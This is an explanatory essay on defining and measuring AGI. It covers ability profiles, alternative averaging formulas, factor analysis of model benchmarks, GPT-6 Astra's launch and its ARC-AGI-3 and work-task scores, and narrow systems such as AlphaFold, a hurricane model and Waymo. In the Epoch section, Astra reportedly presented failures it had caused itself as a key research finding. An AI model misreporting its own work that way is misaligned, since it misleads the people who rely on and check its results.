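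Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a whole system with its tools, so they could reasonably give some points for memory to a chatbot that keeps notes and consults them later. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether the model itself has the ability. By that standard, looking up notes is a substitute for learning, much as it is for a person with amnesia.

GPT-5 differs from GPT-4 in much more than scale, so comparing the two can't show how much compute alone contributed. Khoja, who co-wrote the definition paper, and Hiscott attribute GPT-5's gains mainly to image support, audio support, a much larger context window and better mathematics. Ten of the 30 extra points are for vision and hearing, and two are for working memory that involves images or several kinds of input. GPT-4 scored nothing in these areas, which account for 40% of the gain, because it handled only text. Another 13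 points are for reasoning and mathematics, after OpenAI had introduced models that work through a problem at length before answering.

Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close most of the remaining gaps. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. Some failures of reasoning may be failures of perception, since leading models score 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they get the puzzles as text. Invented facts also look fixable, since GPT-5 made things up on more than 30% of the questions in a test called SimpleQA, but Anthropic's Claude models did this much less often.

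Memory storage is the exception, because Khoja and Hiscott think it needs a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models. Khoja nonetheless gave a 50% chance that some company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on their article, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident. The forecast is one researcher's judgment, and it depends heavily on the breakthrough, because a model that scores zero for memory storage cannot score more than 90 overall.

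### What an average hides

In a simple total, ten points for mathematics make up for a zero in memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that general intelligence doesn't work like this. Human abilities depend on each other, as reasoning does on working memory, and the weakest part of a complex system often limits the whole. Fourati therefore uses the generalised mean,

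*M*_*p* = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*),

where *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores on *n* abilities and *p* sets how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of all the scores multiplied together. When *p* is −1, it is the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity only the lowest score counts. For a system that scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another, the arithmetic mean is 50, the geometric mean 30 and the harmonic mean 18.

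To avoid choosing a single value of *p*, Fourati averages the result over all values from −1 to 1:

AUC = ½ ∫ *M*_*p* d*p*, with *p* running from −1 to 1.

AUC stands for "area under the curve". Fourati used an earlier set of scores for GPT-5 that added up to 58.

| | Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1) | *p* = 0.5 | Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
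| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

By this measure, GPT-5 is about a quarter of the way to AGI instead of more than half. But the figure depends on how the formula treats zeros. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a single zero should make the result zero however good the other scores are. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with 0.000001, which he says can be viewed as a minimal detectable competence, though no measurement supports that number.

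GPT-5's nine current scores above zero, written as fractions, multiply to about 0.00726. Multiplying this by the value that replaces its one zero and taking the tenth root gives the geometric mean. GPT-4 has four zeros, so the replacement value affects its geometric mean even more.

| Replacement for zero | GPT-4, geometric mean | GPT-5, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9% | 39% |
| 0.0001 | 1.5% | 24% |
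| 0.000001 (Fourati's choice) | 0.2% | 15% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5's geometric mean can therefore be anything from 0% to 39%, depending on the floor, which has nothing to do with GPT-5. The result also depends on the units. Fourati's formula defines the scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where a floor of 0.000001 would give GPT-5 about 10%, but his published 16% fits only if he wrote the scores as fractions. With GPT-5's current scores, raising the floor from 0.000001 to 0.01 also increases the AUC from about 23% to about 36%, which undermines Fourati's suggestion that 24% is an upper bound on GPT-5's general competence.

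GPT-5's zero depends on how the abilities are divided. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* points out that an older version of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. Merging GPT-5's scores of 0 and 4 into a single score of 2 would leave no zeros in its profile. The geometric mean of the nine abilities would then be 54% without any floor, while the arithmetic mean would rise only from 57% to 61%. Fourati's measure, which is meant to be the stricter of the two, is far more sensitive to how the abilities are divided.

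Fourati supports his AUC scores by noting that they resemble results on other hard tests. GPT-5's 24% is fairly close to the 10% to 18% that versions of it scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a broad test of reasoning. These are only two rough matches between percentages that measure different things. The same method gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro 67% on a set of 17 benchmarks, none of which tests whether a model keeps what it learns from one session to the next. Fourati rightly warns that any such score reflects only the abilities tested.

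His basic objection still holds, and Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system could score 90 overall and still have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile with the total, which shows the zero without anyone having to choose a replacement for it. GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on every ability, so it cannot rank lower whichever mean is used.

### Choices behind the total

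Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights to prioritise breadth, and acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. Doubling the weights of knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, for example, would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 66%. GPT-5 got full marks only in mathematics and in reading and writing, so it could reach 100% only if every other ability were ignored.

The paper lists other limitations: the abilities leave out bodily skills such as movement, the examples are all in English and reflect particular cultures, and the knowledge questions sample only some subjects. The standard is also higher than "well-educated" might suggest, because a score of 100 requires mastery in all ten areas, which a person with a university degree could easily lack. A model that scores a little below 100 might therefore match many educated adults.

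The score also does not measure economic value or autonomy. A narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions, so Hendrycks and colleagues reject profit as a test of AGI. A model might in principle score 100 without ever starting a task on its own. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* praises the precision of the comparison with a well-educated adult, but criticises the definition for not stating whether performing well when prompted is enough.

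### Does one general factor describe AI models?

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is built on differences between people, so it may not fit machines. It has a general factor at the top because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which Charles Spearman described in 1904. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in AI by treating models as the test-takers. He argues that "general intelligence" in psychology means this correlation between abilities, not just having many of them.

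Krakauer compared 19 models on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. That combination accounted for 90% of the variation, so a single score captured most of the differences between models on these tests. In people, the general factor in test scores typically accounts for 40% to 60%.

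Some of that is because newer models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the general factor's share of the variation fell to 77%. He also compared models released within the same period. The general factor accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 77% among seven from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes this fall to laboratories specialising, for example in coding or in long chains of reasoning, after a period when they had all built bigger models in much the same way. He concludes that AI is becoming more diverse rather than converging on a single general ability.

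The evidence that a general factor exists is stronger than the evidence that it has declined. Each period included only seven models. For the newest models, Krakauer had complete results from only four, on four tests, and he accepts that this is too little data to confirm a second factor. In the larger samples, a standard check retained only one factor. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As models approach the maximum score on a test, their results bunch together, which can weaken correlations even if no model has specialised.

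A further problem with Krakauer's evidence for trade-offs is that much of it would appear whatever models were tested. After subtracting the general factor, he finds that seven of the ten correlations between tests are negative, and infers that models gain at some tasks at the expense of others. But the factor weights the five tests almost equally, so what is left of each model's scores has to add up to roughly zero. When five quantities add up to zero and vary by similar amounts, the correlations between them average −0.25. Krakauer's average is −0.24, so the general tilt towards negative values does not reflect real specialisation, although the correlations between particular pairs of tests may.

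Even a perfect general factor would not make a model AGI. Three models could score 20, 50 and 80 respectively on both mathematics and coding, and all score zero on memory storage. A single factor would explain every difference between them, but none could remember anything. Memory storage wouldn't show up in the analysis, because the models don't differ in it. Krakauer's findings therefore don't undermine the comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

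Psychologists can learn a lot about a person from a short test because human abilities are correlated in known ways. If AI abilities are correlated differently, or if the correlations change from one generation of models to the next, a few correct answers may show much less about a model. Hendrycks and colleagues partly guard against this by testing many narrow abilities separately and treating their sample questions as illustrations rather than a complete exam.

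Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would do without a hidden trait called intelligence altogether. They point out that models with higher scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles are not necessarily the ones that people prefer to use. They define generality as a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks,

*G*(*M*) = E[*f*_*M*(*t*)], with the task *t* drawn from *Q*,

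where *f*_*M*(*t*) is how well model *M* does on task *t*, and *Q* gives the probability of each task. Because two models with the same average may fail in different places, they also want to know how quickly success declines as tasks get harder. This avoids the argument over whether machines have a general factor, but somebody still has to choose *Q*. If it consists mostly of written exams, GPT-5 will look close to human. If it includes many jobs that depend on remembering what happened last week, the same model will look much worse.

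## GPT-6 Astra and the claim that the AGI era has begun

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Within days, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Astra is more capable than GPT-4. It is harder to say whether it is also AGI, because supporters and critics of that claim often use different definitions.

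Astra is a language model built to operate software as well as answer questions. In a launch video, it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court. OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors used to train AI, in the company's largest training run so far. For the first time at OpenAI, earlier models played a significant part in supervising the training.

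Astra was also the first model to reach the "critical" cybersecurity level in OpenAI's safety framework. At that level, a model can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing and first gave access to a limited set of organisations. It also made the released version refuse advanced hacking tasks, according to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. A specific dangerous ability triggered these precautions, and OpenAI would have had the same reasons for them without any claim about AGI.

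### A declaration with no legal force

Brockman hedged the claim. At the briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

Earlier versions of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft tied Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology to whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft could have lost a great deal if OpenAI declared AGI, so it would have had every reason to contest a weak claim. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded shortly before the launch, the interviewer described AGI as finally out of the agreement, and Brockman did not correct this. OpenAI can now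 use the term without anyone having to verify it. Siegler regards it as marketing, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apparently does too. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes him calling AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast not long before.

AGI Society points out that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects that this definition rests on a value judgment. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward, and the definition puts productivity above things such as care and ethical judgment. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans",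 which is even vaguer. The charter's definition can at least be tested in principle, by comparing Astra's work with work that people are paid to do.

### Learning games without instructions

Brockman's best evidence was a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation. The test consists of 135 hand-made, turn-based games. The player, human or AI, gets no instructions and has to find out what each action does, work out the goal, make a plan and apply what it learned on one level to the next. The designers left out cultural knowledge that a model could have picked up from its training text. The score depends on which levels the player completes and how many actions it needs.

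For comparison, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two untrained people have solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all.

In spring 2026, the leading models scored close to zero on these games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The foundation reviewed 160 recordings to find out what went wrong. In one game, Opus identified within six moves that one action turned a bucket and another poured paint, but it never combined the two to reproduce the target picture. Both models repeatedly misidentified new games as familiar ones such as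 Tetris or Frogger. In another game, Opus passed the first level with a wrong theory of what clicking did, kept using that theory, and got stuck on the second.

Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software that connected it to the games. A model plays by answering a series of requests. In the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, it can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The other set-up, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, uses OpenAI's own memory features. These preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compress the record when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both set-ups at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

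| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did about equally well at every level of effort when its reasoning was preserved, but needed a great deal of effort for even partial success when it was not. Most of the difference between a mediocre result and a nearly perfect one therefore came from whether Astra kept its reasoning.

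The spring models used the standard set-up, so the like-for-like improvement is from 0.43% to 62.7%, still a very large gain for a few months. OpenAI instead listed Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Opus 5. OpenAI explained in a footnote that it ran Astra on its own set-up, with two settings changed to better match real-world use, but the footnote doesn't give the set-up for the other two models.

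It is less clear which figure should be used to judge AGI. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up, where the model must decide for itself what to remember. On that view, Astra falls well short. But the human players, who had no scratch pad, could remember what they were thinking a moment earlier, and preserving a model's reasoning arguably puts it in a similar position. The choice depends on whether AGI is a property of a model or of a whole system, and Burnell and colleagues decided in favour of the system. Either way, the test covers memory within a game and does not show whether Astra would remember the game a week later.

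With its reasoning preserved and effort at the maximum, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected humans to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. The recordings show Astra reducing each game to a compact set of rules, with its own shorthand for objects, positions and planned moves. In a separate test, where it could also write and run code, it built new tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat, track moving patrols and check its predictions against what happened.

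People still cost less per game than Astra. The foundation paid its human players about $12.78 per attempted game, before bonuses. The Astra run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817. Even if that run had covered all 135 games, it would have cost about $139 a game, more than ten times as much.

ARC Prize calls the result a step change and a major milestone, but states, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." When it launched the test, it warned that a full score would not prove AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales similarly writes in Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence, the ability to handle new problems, but leaves out many other parts of human intelligence. Walsh was also confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, but he did not name any.

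Later scores support ARC Prize's caution. In ARC Prize's *Results*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 all scored above 97% in November 2026. If a nearly full score proved AGI, all three companies would have it. The same list shows that a high score on one test can be followed by a very low score on the next. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the earlier set of still puzzles, and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. A model that has mastered ARC-AGI-3 could do just as badly on its successor.

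### Tests of ordinary work

The charter's definition concerns paid work, and Astra did less well on tests closer to that. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test owned by Zapier, which sells software for automating office tasks. No model had passed 40% before, but Astra still fell short on more than half of the test. The size of the advance over GPT-5.6 Sol is unclear, because OpenAI gives that model 18.1%, while Zapier's announcement, reposted in eChai Ventures' *GPT 6 Astra is here. We ran the numbers on AutomationBench*, gives it 28.8%.

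Astra scored 72.6% on the OSWorld 2.0 computer-use tasks that work without the internet, compared with 70.2% for Anthropic's Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Models got credit for finishing part of a task, so these scores are not the share of tasks completed. Astra's gain over GPT-5.6 Sol was larger in speed. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75.

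Fortune (2026) compared versions of OpenAI's launch announcement and found that the company had changed several scores after publishing it. For a while, changed scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 made Astra's lead in mathematics look larger than in the first version. Astra's own score in mathematics did not change.

Averages across many tests make Astra look like one of several leading models rather than the first of a new kind. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. OpenAI's own table also includes an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, on which Astra scored 61.2 and Fable 5.1 65.7. If Astra's overall ability made it AGI, it would be hard to deny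 the same status to Fable 5.1, which came out in the same week.

Epoch AI has also tested whether models could do its employees' jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Each task had a list of requirements that Epoch would apply to a person's work, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for the highest average score, at 65%.

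Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of the tasks if a person had handed them in, so this result doesn't amount to two-thirds of a job. The requirements the models met tended to be the easier ones. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the answer length limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do. That finding was false, and if an employee had made the same mistake, someone else would have had to notice it.

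In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

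These few tasks come from one research organisation, and Epoch's method makes it more likely that a model will fail all of them. Hong and colleagues removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If evaluators drop a task once a model passes it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. The results are good evidence that Astra cannot replace a researcher at Epoch, but they can't show what share of all work it could do.

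### Astra against four definitions

| Definition of AGI | Evidence on Astra | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | 41.4% on AutomationBench; failed every task in Epoch's October test | Not met, on the evidence so far |
| Can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently (ARC Prize) | Beat the human baseline on 96% of levels with its reasoning preserved; 62.7% in the standard set-up | Met for one kind of game, untested for most skills |
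| Matches a well-educated adult in ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No published score | Not tested |
| Open-ended ability through language (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Handles requests of almost any kind in words | Met, as it was by GPT-4 |

Astra most clearly fails OpenAI's own definition, though this is not quite proven, because AutomationBench and OSWorld scores do not by themselves show how well people would do. Epoch's test does use a human standard, but it covers a narrow range of work. The Remote Labor Index is a broader comparison. It measures the share of real freelance projects, such as recreating a client's engagement ring as a 3D model with a different stone, in which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. The newest models in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* are Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so it does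 not include a result for Astra. The charter's definition also makes no exception for physical work, such as building a house or bathing a patient, which a model that can only operate a computer cannot do.

Under ARC Prize's definition, Astra has made real progress. In June 2026, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* tested the claim that current systems were AGI against several kinds of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on learning new skills; on that measure, the best competition entry of 2025 had solved 24% of a private set of ARC-AGI puzzles. Astra's results would make that failure much less clear-cut. The paper left the economic definition undecided for lack of evidence about whether AI was replacing labour, and Astra's launch did not supply any.

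There is a real gap on the educated-adult definition. GPT-5 scored zero there for memory storage, and Astra's score would depend on what counts as memory. In OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can keep notes when its context window fills up and search earlier windows for details the notes left out. Hendrycks and colleagues would call this a workaround. Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system stores memories in its parameters or on a "scratchpad" is a detail, and that what matters is whether it can learn from you and adapt to your needs. Astra might get most of the points for memory on his view and none on theirs. A user would probably side with Brockman as long as the notes worked. But the notes would fall short for skills that are hard to write down, such as knowing from months of experience when a colleague's figures look wrong.

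AGI Society adds a rule that all four definitions need: evidence about one system should not count for another. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about how fluids move. A stronger internal model had found the solution, and Astra then formalised and verified the proof, so Astra should not be credited with the discovery.

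### The case that AGI arrived in 2023

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig date the arrival of AGI about three years earlier than Brockman does. Their main criterion is generality, and George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, explains why Agüera y Arcas thinks language brings it. Predicting the next word is as specific a task as playing chess, but the resulting models can do things nobody trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Once a model can understand any request, there is no fixed limit to what people can ask it to do.

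People who lose the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music, which suggests that language and reasoning are separate faculties in humans. Agüera y Arcas argues that language models are different because their linguistic and reasoning abilities are not cleanly separated. They can also use other programs for tasks they do poorly.

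ARC-AGI-3 is a harder test of the idea. GPT-5.5 had an excellent command of language, but it scored less than 0.5% on games that untrained people can learn. Evidently, a model can accept any request without being able to carry it out. Agüera y Arcas could answer that Astra, another language model, mastered the games a few months later. That supports the view that language is a good foundation for general ability, but gives much less support to the view that GPT-4 already had it.

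If the threshold for AGI is set this low, the label conveys very little. It would cover both a model that could not reliably do school mathematics and one that OpenAI restricted because it could break into well-protected systems. A government that wanted to know which to worry about would still have to test them.

### The case that it has not arrived

Ben Goertzel, who helped to establish AGI as a field of research, has been using Astra and told Musser that it does only what he could do on his own, but faster. He values the speed but finds the model lacks a creative spark. His objection sets a high standard, because a system that could do everything Goertzel can, and do it faster, would be well above the level of an educated adult. The objection is strongest against people who use AGI to mean something like superintelligence, and Goertzel himself calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

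Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness objects to how models learn. In his view, a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet or use vast amounts of computing power to answer simple questions. It would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, but would learn and reason better.

Bach's point shows that ARC Prize's phrase "as efficiently as a human can" is ambiguous. Astra needed fewer moves than people to learn a new game, but the count of moves leaves out its earlier training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. A defender of Astra can reply that evolution and years of childhood also prepare people, and that a model needs to be trained only once before it can learn any number of new things. Even so, Bach would expect an AGI to learn a whole profession from a few textbooks, and no test in ARC Prize's series measures that.

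The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, responded to Huang by pointing to a test he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Completing at least eight of its ten very different tasks would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The test is useful because the tasks were chosen before Astra existed, so neither enthusiasts nor sceptics can adjust them to fit the result, and because a system can't pass by excelling at only one or two. The tasks and the threshold of eight are still Marcus and Brundage's choices, but Huang had offered no test at all.

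Some observers prefer a label in between. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, described Fable 5.2 as "jagged AGI" or almost AGI. Mollick had asked it, among other things, to hack some hardware, start a profitable business and do original academic research. The phrase also fits the evidence on Astra quite well, though if AGI requires competence in every area, jaggedness is a reason not to use the term.

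### Whether current methods are enough

Even people who agree that AGI has not arrived disagree about whether it needs new ideas or just further scaling of existing methods. Astra does not settle this, because outsiders can't tell how much of its improvement came from scale. It was OpenAI's largest training run, but OpenAI also credits years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and Brockman declined to discuss the model's size or architecture.

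Brockman's view combines the two. He told Stratechery that progress looks like a smooth exponential from a distance but is a series of shifts in method up close. His example is memory. Two years earlier, he said, people would have insisted that models needed very long context windows, but shorter ones with written notes have gone "unreasonably far". If he is right, most uses may not need the breakthrough that Khoja and Hiscott thought memory storage required. Bach would presumably answer that even a system that takes notes well has the wrong foundations if it needs so much data and computation.

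Expert forecasts vary with the wording of the question. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites survey results from before Astra in which the median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027. Full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same thing, reached a 50% chance only in 2116, 69 years later.

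After the launch, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind. In a debate that Patel published later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Erdil put the chance that rapid, self-reinforcing progress would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. Both men had seen what Astra could do and were forecasting AI well beyond it. Their thresholds are also much higher than an educated adult's abilities, so either forecast could be right even if Brockman was too.

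## AlphaFold, hurricane forecasting and driverless cars: what specialised systems do well

Developers who worry about general models can instead build systems that do one job. Gary Marcus recommended this in the New York Times in 2025, citing AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and Waymo's driverless cars. Google DeepMind's hurricane model is another example. All three are narrow and very good at their work but otherwise have little in common, so they are a reasonable test of whether narrowness itself makes a system safer.

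### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in about twenty kinds. The chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can determine this shape in the laboratory, for example by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, but this is slow and sometimes fails. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind introduced in 2020, predicts the shape in four steps.

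1. The user enters the protein's sequence, a string of letters with one letter for each amino acid.
2. The program finds related proteins in other organisms and lines up their sequences. If two positions tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change on one side of a contact often has to be matched on the other.
3. A neural network combines these clues with the known shapes of similar proteins, where there are any, and produces a position in space for each atom.
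4. The network also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how well that part of the prediction would match a laboratory result.

The confidence score matters for safety because it shows users which parts of a prediction to doubt. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, which covers 98.5% of human proteins, compared the scores with laboratory structures for 10,215 protein chains and found the scores well calibrated. Low scores are common on loose stretches of a protein, often appropriately, because these stretches may have no fixed shape to predict.

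AlphaFold proved its accuracy in CASP, a contest that researchers have run every two years since 1994. As *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains, the organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose shapes nobody has published, and teams have three weeks to return predictions. Independent assessors then compare these with the laboratory results. The main score, GDT_TS, is the average of the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions when the predicted shape is laid over the real one. A prediction with 60%, 80%, 90% and 98% of its amino acids inside the four limits would score 82.

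According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, accuracy in the contest improved slowly until 2016, jumped in 2018, and jumped much further with AlphaFold 2 in 2020. Its developers also tested it on structures released after they had collected its training data. They report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that it remained accurate, so it had not simply memorised its examples.

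AlphaFold 3 followed in May 2024. It predicts how proteins and other biological molecules interact (Fortune, 2024), which is what drug designers most need to know, because a drug usually works by attaching to a protein. In 2026, Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company, announced a successor, IsoDDE. In the company's own tests, IsoDDE more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard set of proteins paired with small molecules, and could find new places for a drug to attach from the protein's sequence alone.

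### The hurricane model

Forecasters used to need two kinds of computer model for a hurricane. Coarse models of the whole globe were best at predicting its track, because large air currents steer the storm, while detailed local models were best at predicting its strength. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext*, published in Nature in August 2026, describes a single AI model that predicts both. The model learned from nearly 20 terabytes of data on the global atmosphere and from records of almost 5,000 past storms. Given the current weather, it predicts what comes next, then repeats the process from each new prediction to forecast up to 15 days ahead.

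The model adds small random disturbances to produce many forecasts for the same storm. If 120 of 1,000 forecasts have hurricane-force winds reaching a town, forecasters can put the chance at about 12%. The model made 50 forecasts at a time in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026, and the larger number makes rare disasters easier to catch. An outcome with a 1% chance would be missing from all 50 forecasts about 60% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.6), but would almost certainly appear at least once in 1,000.

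For storms from 2023 to 2025, the model gave an average of at least a day more warning than the leading operational models, according to the Nature abstract reprinted in Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts*. Its three-day forecasts were about as accurate as earlier two-day ones, with an average position error of around 100 km. Google DeepMind equates the gain to roughly a decade of ordinary progress. During the 2025 season, the model helped the US National Hurricane Center predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and strike Jamaica.

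Although the hurricane forecasting model is specialised, nobody fully understands why it works so well. It uses data on a grid of 28 km squares, and meteorologists had thought that predicting a storm's strength required far finer detail.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's robotaxis are highly autonomous but narrow, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade them accordingly. The robotaxis are at Level 4 on the standard scale of driving automation, which means they do all the driving without human supervision, but only under certain conditions.

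By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. It publishes percentages and differences, from which the underlying counts can be calculated. The intervals below assume that crashes are independent random events and that the human crash rate is known exactly.

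| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Even the lower ends of these ranges are large improvements. People don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the injury figure for human drivers to compensate. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The figures for airbags and serious injuries don't include it.

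Waymo supplies its own mileage, and its researchers developed the method for comparing its crash rates with human benchmarks. Kusano and colleagues used that method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered the first 56.7 million miles. They found the largest reduction at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower than the human benchmark, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%.

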